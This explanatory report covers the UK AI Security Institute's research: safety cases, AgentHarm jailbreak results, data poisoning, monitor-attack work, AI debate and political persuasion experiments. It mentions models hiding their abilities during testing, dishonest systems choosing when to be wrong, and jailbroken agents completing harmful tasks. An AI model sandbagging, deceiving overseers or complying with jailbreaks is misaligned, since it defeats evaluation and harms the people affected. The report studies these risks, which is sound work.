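In November 2024, the institute and GovAI published a template for one kind of safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that, even without safeguards, a model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyber-attacks. Developers already make this argument implicitly when they cite low test scores as evidence of safety. Writing out every step would let critics see exactly where they disagree.

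The developer starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is too broad to test, so the developer divides it into narrower claims, first separating familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, the developer has to show that it will watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.

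For familiar attacks, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer can focus on the easiest scenarios, because a model that fails at those probably can't manage harder ones.

The developer then chooses test tasks to represent the scenario. Goemans and colleagues used two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. Ideally, people at different skill levels also attempt the tasks, so the developer knows what score would be worrying. If the model can't raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer can claim that it poses no unacceptable risk in this scenario.

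Each claim can fail, and a good safety case lists the ways.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can deal with new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan | Harm spreads too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| The scenarios cover the main dangers | Published research, outside review | Some methods of attack are secret |
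| The tasks are a good guide to real attacks | Experiments with people, expert opinion | Testers choose tasks the model does badly on, or separate scores miss how skills combine |
| The model scored below the danger level | Test results, independent checks | Testers make a mistake in running or interpreting the test |
| Testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of their methods, extra training on similar tasks | Attackers have better methods or data, or the model hides its ability |

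An AI model that fails in an easy scenario could still help with a harder one, so the reasoning about easy scenarios is weaker for models than for people. In the institute's 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1 often made mistakes in basic tool use but solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models tested could.

There is also too little evidence from human volunteers. Experiments with them are expensive, and volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives. Without good data on what non-experts and apprentices can do, a developer can't tell which score is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that this gap makes the whole argument less credible.

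They also treated each claim as simply true or false, and suggested that future versions use probabilities. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

In its post *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI warned that confidence in such an argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger level. Models reached that point within 18 months. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving most of the institute's apprentice-level challenges and could finish a simulated attack on a company's network. A developer could hardly use this template to defend releasing such a model, and would instead have to show that its safeguards worked.

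### Criticism from safety engineers

Specialists in older kinds of safety case think AI researchers have adopted the name but not enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, pointed out that engineers in industries such as aerospace work on a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement. They argued that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made as they developed it, not because it didn't crash in testing. The cyber template mainly concerns the decision to release a finished model, so it leaves out most of what the developer could have done differently in training.

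Goemans and colleagues had conceded much of this in advance. They chose to focus on release decisions and thought a full safety case for a frontier model was not yet feasible. AISI also said a full case would cover matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

Feakins and colleagues objected more specifically that the template gives evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They are right that something is missing, because a monitoring plan shows that a developer is looking for new attacks but not that the developer would notice one in time.

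They worry more broadly about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to approve a decision it has already made. They see a similar concern in the work of Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because the developer that writes the case also wants to sell the model, and it is a good reason to have outsiders with the skill to scrutinise the case.

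### From one team to several

The institute later split the safety case team because, in Irving's view, existing risks need different work from those that haven't appeared yet. Staff could attack developers' existing safeguards against misuse, but for control research they had to simulate the defences at first.

Irving noted in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors of the kind his colleagues had been simulating. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitors. Its staff had practised on simulations for years before there were real monitors to test, which is a good argument for studying some risks early.

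In its March 2025 statement *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI explained how its three mitigation teams fit together. It said the gap between what AI could do and the measures to keep it safe was growing fast. Safeguards against misuse aren't designed to withstand a model that tries to get around them.

AI control is meant to limit the harm such a model could do. The institute had a control team by the time of the statement, and had published a sketch of a control safety case in January, according to AISI's *Safety Cases*. But control may stop working once models become too capable for people to check what they do, so the alignment team looks for ways to build models that wouldn't try to cause harm.

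### AgentHarm and other safeguards research

In February 2025 the institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It says developers' safety teams adopt its principles, though it doesn't name the developers. That May it published an example of a safety case based on safeguards. A developer needs this kind of safety case when its model has become too capable for the developer to argue that it is unable to cause harm.

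The safeguards team had already worked with the company Gray Swan AI on a test of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models tools and harmful tasks, such as finding someone who sells fake passports and emailing them an order. Most earlier research had put harmful questions to chatbots.

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. Versions with hints or fewer details bring the total to 440. All the tools are simulated, so an agent that searches for a passport forger gets an invented website, and any email it sends is not delivered.

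An agent earns partial credit for each part of a task it completes. Fixed rules determine most of the marks, for example by checking whether the agent wrote to the correct address. A second AI model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the agent's email asks for a passport, so any mistakes it makes can affect the score less than if it marked the whole task.

Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent does well on the harmless version and badly on the harmful one, it is probably refusing the harmful task rather than unable to do it. The researchers kept 30% of the tasks private in case developers trained models on the public ones.

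They tested 15 models, first with plain requests and then with a simple jailbreak. The table shows four of them. The score is the average credit each model earned on harmful tasks, so a lower score is safer.

| Model | Score, plain request | Refusals | Score, jailbreak | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
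| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

A technical fault excluded about 16% of the tasks for Gemini, so its figures are less comparable with those of the other models. The differences between the models are much too large for this to explain. Mistral's model did almost anything it was told, while Claude usually refused until the researchers used the jailbreak. The jailbreak didn't make Claude less competent. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9% on harmful ones and 82% on harmless ones.

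The researchers also tried a simple remedy, adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Under the jailbreak, this raised GPT-4o's refusals from 14% to 89% and Claude's from 17% to 67%, but Mistral's model still refused none of the requests. A developer therefore can't assume a safeguard will work on its own model just because it worked on a competitor's. Andriushchenko and colleagues added that an attacker who knew about the instruction might find a way around it.

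AgentHarm measures an agent's willingness to do harm better than its ability to do it. The tasks are fairly easy and the tools are fake, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent could carry out a serious crime. The benchmark is also only in English and includes no follow-up messages, which a real criminal could send. The models in the table are now old, but the institute has used AgentHarm, including its private tasks, to test newer models before release.

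Safeguards also have to deal with outsiders who tamper with a model that other people use. The institute studied data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their study, published in October 2025, suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. This is worrying because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish, and a successful attacker could influence how an otherwise harmless model behaves.

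Open-weight models are especially hard to protect, because people who download one can run it without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. One possible remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, but warned that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

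### Turning alignment into smaller problems

Alignment researchers want methods that will work on AI systems far more capable than any they can test. The institute's alignment team starts by sketching a safety case for a promising method. Where a claim in the sketch has no evidence, the team tries to turn the gap into a separate problem that a specialist could solve without solving alignment as a whole.

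The team began with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide the very information that people need to keep it safe. Its first method was Irving's idea of debate between AI systems. In May 2025 it published a sketch of a safety case for debate with four main claims:

- Training has taught the systems to debate well.
- The rules of the debate reward correct answers.
- The systems will behave much the same after release as they did in training.
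- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

In some debates, a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to refute it, even though the rules are meant to favour the honest side. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It belongs to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, so a complexity theorist could make progress on it without being an expert in AI safety.

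The last claim also has a serious gap. A system that gives one wrong answer in 1,000 will make about ten mistakes in 10,000 answers. If the mistakes are random, most of them probably won't matter. But if the system can choose when to be wrong, it could make all ten on the most important questions.

One of the team's published problems, "eliciting bad contexts", is to find the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. Interpretability researchers could attempt this without explaining everything that happens inside a model. Meanwhile, other researchers could improve debate, assuming that someone will solve this problem.

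The team thought the existing theoretical problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. But the solutions might not combine into a safe system. If debate did not work, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem would lose much of its value, although a way to find bad behaviour would be useful with almost any method. Honesty is not enough on its own, because an honest system can still be wrong. Irving wrote in 2026 that no single approach to alignment was very likely to work, which is a good reason to fund many people to try different ones.

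### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

By March 2025 the institute had set up the Challenge Fund, which offered academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. The largest grant would pay one researcher at the institute's £145,000 salary ceiling for about 16 months.

The Alignment Project, which the government announced that summer, offered up to £1 million per project. It started with £15 million, according to the government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*. The institute's partners in the fund included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the project also provides access to computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists. AISI's *Our priority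 research areas* groups the institute's research questions by discipline, so that academics can go straight to those in their own field.

In February 2026 the institute announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the projects came from eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all the money went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, but the government was planning a second round, so the true average is probably lower.

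OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and the institute tests OpenAI's models. The money probably has little effect on the tests, because it is a small sum for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. It is also fair for AI companies to help pay for research into making their products safe. Still, the institute may find it awkward to fund work that embarrasses a sponsor. It could reassure people by publishing how it chooses projects when a sponsor has an interest in the result.

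### Grants or staff?

The institute couldn't simply have spent the £27 million on hiring researchers, although at its pay ceiling the money would cover about 186 years of their time, before pensions, payroll taxes and computing. Much of the money came from outside funders who had chosen to support a grant programme, and many good theorists with university jobs wouldn't want to become civil servants. Grants let the institute get part of their time without asking them to leave their universities.

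Grants are slow, however. Initial applications for the Alignment Project were due on 10 September 2025, more than five months before the government announced the first awards. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor. AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but it is hard on small non-profits with little cash and on mathematicians, who can't predict when they will finish a proof.

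Safeguards research is better done by permanent staff than through grants, because a new model or jailbreak can change what researchers need to do that week. They also need access to defences that companies don't show to everyone. For example, the institute tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Alignment theory suits grants better, since much of it needs no secret information and its problems don't change with every new model.

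The institute lost several of its alignment researchers to Resolution, Irving's new non-profit, in the summer of 2026. In March it had expected to reopen grant applications that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The departures may have contributed to the change, since even a grant programme needs good staff to write the problems, recognise promising proposals and notice when a project is not making progress.

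### Whether it belongs in government

Irving no longer thought that most safety research belonged in AI companies, but he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that some of it is still easiest to do there, such as work that needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models. People at these companies can start to think that only this kind of research matters. He blamed this, along with culture and "a dose of groupthink", for the narrow range of strategies that companies' safety teams pursue.

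This is an argument for independent research, which non-profits can also do, and they can raise more money for it. Resolution's base grant of about £80 million is roughly three times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. If the institute's only aim were to produce as much alignment theory as possible, it could reasonably leave most of the work to organisations like Resolution.

Government has a stronger reason to keep some of these researchers. If companies start using safety cases to justify releasing dangerous models, officials will need colleagues who can find the weak step in the argument, and people who have tried to write a safety case are more likely to find it. These researchers can also help in negotiations. In Irving's first days at the institute, colleagues asked him to check the technical details in the safety commitments that companies were about to make at the 2024 Seoul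 summit.

Work on remedies creates a new conflict of interest for the institute. If it helps a company design a safeguard and then tests it, its staff may want the safeguard to pass. The institute can limit this by having people who had no part in the design run the test, and by asking an outside organisation to repeat it when the result matters most.

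## Studies of how AI affects people and society

The social tests that the Taskforce showed at Bletchley in 2023, on career advice and stereotyped images, had no human participants. Tests like these can show that a model treats people differently, but not whether anyone would take its advice. By 2025 the institute was running experiments with tens of thousands of people to find out how AI changes what they think.

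### From one research area to two teams

Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over the societal work in February 2024, when Rumman Chowdhury left. By May 2025 that work was split between two teams, one studying the effects of talking to AI systems and the other studying how people use them.

The Human Influence team studies how conversations with AI affect people. AISI says the team is concerned with deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. In one experiment, a player acts as a detective and chats with a target to work out the target's gender. The target is told to either be honest or lie. A chatbot can take either role, so the researchers can compare how well people and AI systems deceive and spot deception. Because the lies are harmless, the team can study manipulation without hurting anyone.

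The Societal Resilience team studies how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, through usage data, interviews, case studies and field observation. It looks for problems that testing a single model would miss, such as widespread overreliance on AI, or many agents interacting in a way that destabilises a market. The team concentrates on the sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people can't easily avoid AI or haven't agreed to its use.

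### What experiments on people require

Testers can run a model through a set of hacking challenges overnight, but an experiment on persuasion needs a large number of volunteers, because people's opinions vary much more than the effects researchers are looking for. Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. With 500 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 20 × √(2/500), or about 1.3 points. That is small enough to detect an effect of 10 points but far too large to detect an effect of half a point.

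Running experiments on people takes skills that psychologists and political scientists learn but most machine-learning engineers don't. For their main study, the institute's persuasion researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They screened applicants with a short writing test and checked whether people dropping out midway could have distorted the results. They also had to write questions that didn't push people towards an answer, and register their main analyses before the experiments. The institute led the study jointly with academics at the London School of Economics and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

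Unlike software tests, studies of people must also protect their participants' rights. Participants gave informed consent and were debriefed afterwards. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the study, as did a research assurance board inside the institute. Outside approval matters more than usual when a government body runs an experiment that tries to change citizens' political opinions. The researchers also balanced the issues politically so that the state wasn't favouring one party.

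### The persuasion study

The institute and its partners ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It was released as a preprint in July and published in *Science* on 4 December. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, all UK adults. *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) also gives nearly 77,000, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives more than 42,000.

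Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The study covered 707 issues, from healthcare to immigration. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which took about nine minutes.

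The researchers varied the conditions at random. Some models had extra training in persuasion, and some received information about the participant. Each model used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation.

The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much difference each choice made.

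| Change | Difference in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | +2.9 for GPT-4o, +3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | +2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of companies' own chatbots | +0.6 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3, which could be chance |
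| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI that the researchers had trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With this method, a small open Llama model moved opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

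Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on the big companies' models. That is plausible, but they built their own reward model by training a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who copied the method would need records of thousands of conversations with real people, and either OpenAI's unwitting help or another strong model.

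The most surprising result is that the models were hardly more persuasive when they had a participant's age, gender, education, party and reasons for their opinion. Simon calls tailored political messages a recurrent worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used the data of millions of Facebook users.

Facts helped much more. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

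### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers had an AI model check all 466,769 claims from the experiments, and it rated 81% accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

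The researchers then selected the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had started out disagreeing. The models made about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of these, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

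The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for a lot of facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If so, developers could make their models more truthful without making them less convincing. Training the open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, with no loss of persuasiveness.

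The accuracy figures depend on the AI fact-checker. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but all 198 messages in that comparison came from one version of GPT-4o. It may have been less reliable on messages from the other models.

The study measured opinion straight after the conversation and, for GPT-4o only, again a month later. By then, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4, which is still impressive for a nine-minute chat. The participants were paid volunteers who had nobody arguing the other side, whereas voters in an election hear from several parties.

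### Debaters, canvassers and the outside world

The institute's researchers next compared AI with skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary volunteers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight paid hours on research.

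Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. The AI normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits the earlier result on facts, since a slower AI with shorter replies can't supply as many facts.

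Participants give up nothing when they rate an opinion, so the last experiment tested whether AI could persuade them to donate real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Both communicated in writing, however, and canvassers might do better in person.

It is much less clear that AI is persuading many people outside experiments. Simon argues that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would help campaigns but wouldn't transform elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the technology is available to every campaign and intelligence agency, yet there is no evidence of it working in practice.

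Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to chat with the public. The reports don't show that these efforts work, though a successful covert operation would also be hard to detect. To find out whether they work, the institute would need to observe how people use AI in ordinary life, as the Societal Resilience team was set up to do, rather than run more experiments with paid participants.

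### Voters, human-like chatbots and agents

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot probably want information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates, from a survey of 2,499 people, that up to 13% of eligible UK voters and up to 32% of chatbot users used AI in the week before the 2024 election to find political information relevant to their choice. In trials with another 2,858 people, talking to an AI increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out harm from a chatbot deliberately built to persuade.

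In September 2024 AISI published a survey of over a thousand people on whether AI systems should behave like humans. Most UK respondents thought that AI should avoid expressing emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which testers can use to check new models against the preference for disclosure. It tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech.

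In spring 2026 AISI analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, to find out what tasks agents were performing. This monitoring usefully supplements surveys, because people who give an agent a job may not know every step it takes. AISI also ran a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity in common tasks.

### The systemic safety grants

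The institute paid outside researchers to study some of AI's wider effects. On 15 October 2024 it invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 in systemic AI safety, and on 3 April 2025 it announced 20 awards. Grants suit this subject because no single team could know enough about every place where people use AI. A researcher who has spent years studying hospitals, for example, already has contacts there and can see when a new system is changing how doctors work.

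The programme was small. Its 20 projects received at most £4 million in total, compared with the Alignment Project's £27 million, some of which came from outside partners. AISI's blog lists no second call for systemic safety grants up to late October 2026.

### How much of the original concern survived

The main evidence that the institute's scope narrowed is that the government told it not to focus on bias. Some of the remaining social research also has a security purpose. AISI says the abilities it measures in the detective game are one link in a chain of events that could lead to loss of control over AI. It also wants the Human Influence team to help assess cyber-attacks that rely on tricking people.

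But research on people grew a great deal in the same period. As Beaumont noted, the institute's first paper in Science was the persuasion study, not work on cyber-attacks or biology. The systemic safety grants survived the institute's change of name, as the call for proposals came before the change and the awards came after. Some of the plans go well beyond national security. The Human Influence team wanted to find out whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers improves or harms people's wellbeing, and the partnership with Google DeepMind covers AI's effects on the economy.

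The institute therefore largely stopped studying whether AI treats people fairly, though it got much better at measuring AI's influence on them. This loss was avoidable, because an institute that worries about appearing to take sides can still study a politically sensitive subject if it designs the work carefully. The persuasion researchers did so by using balanced issues and outside ethics reviews. They also recorded participants' age, gender and education, data that could help answer the fairness question by showing whether the models gave less accurate information to some groups than to others.
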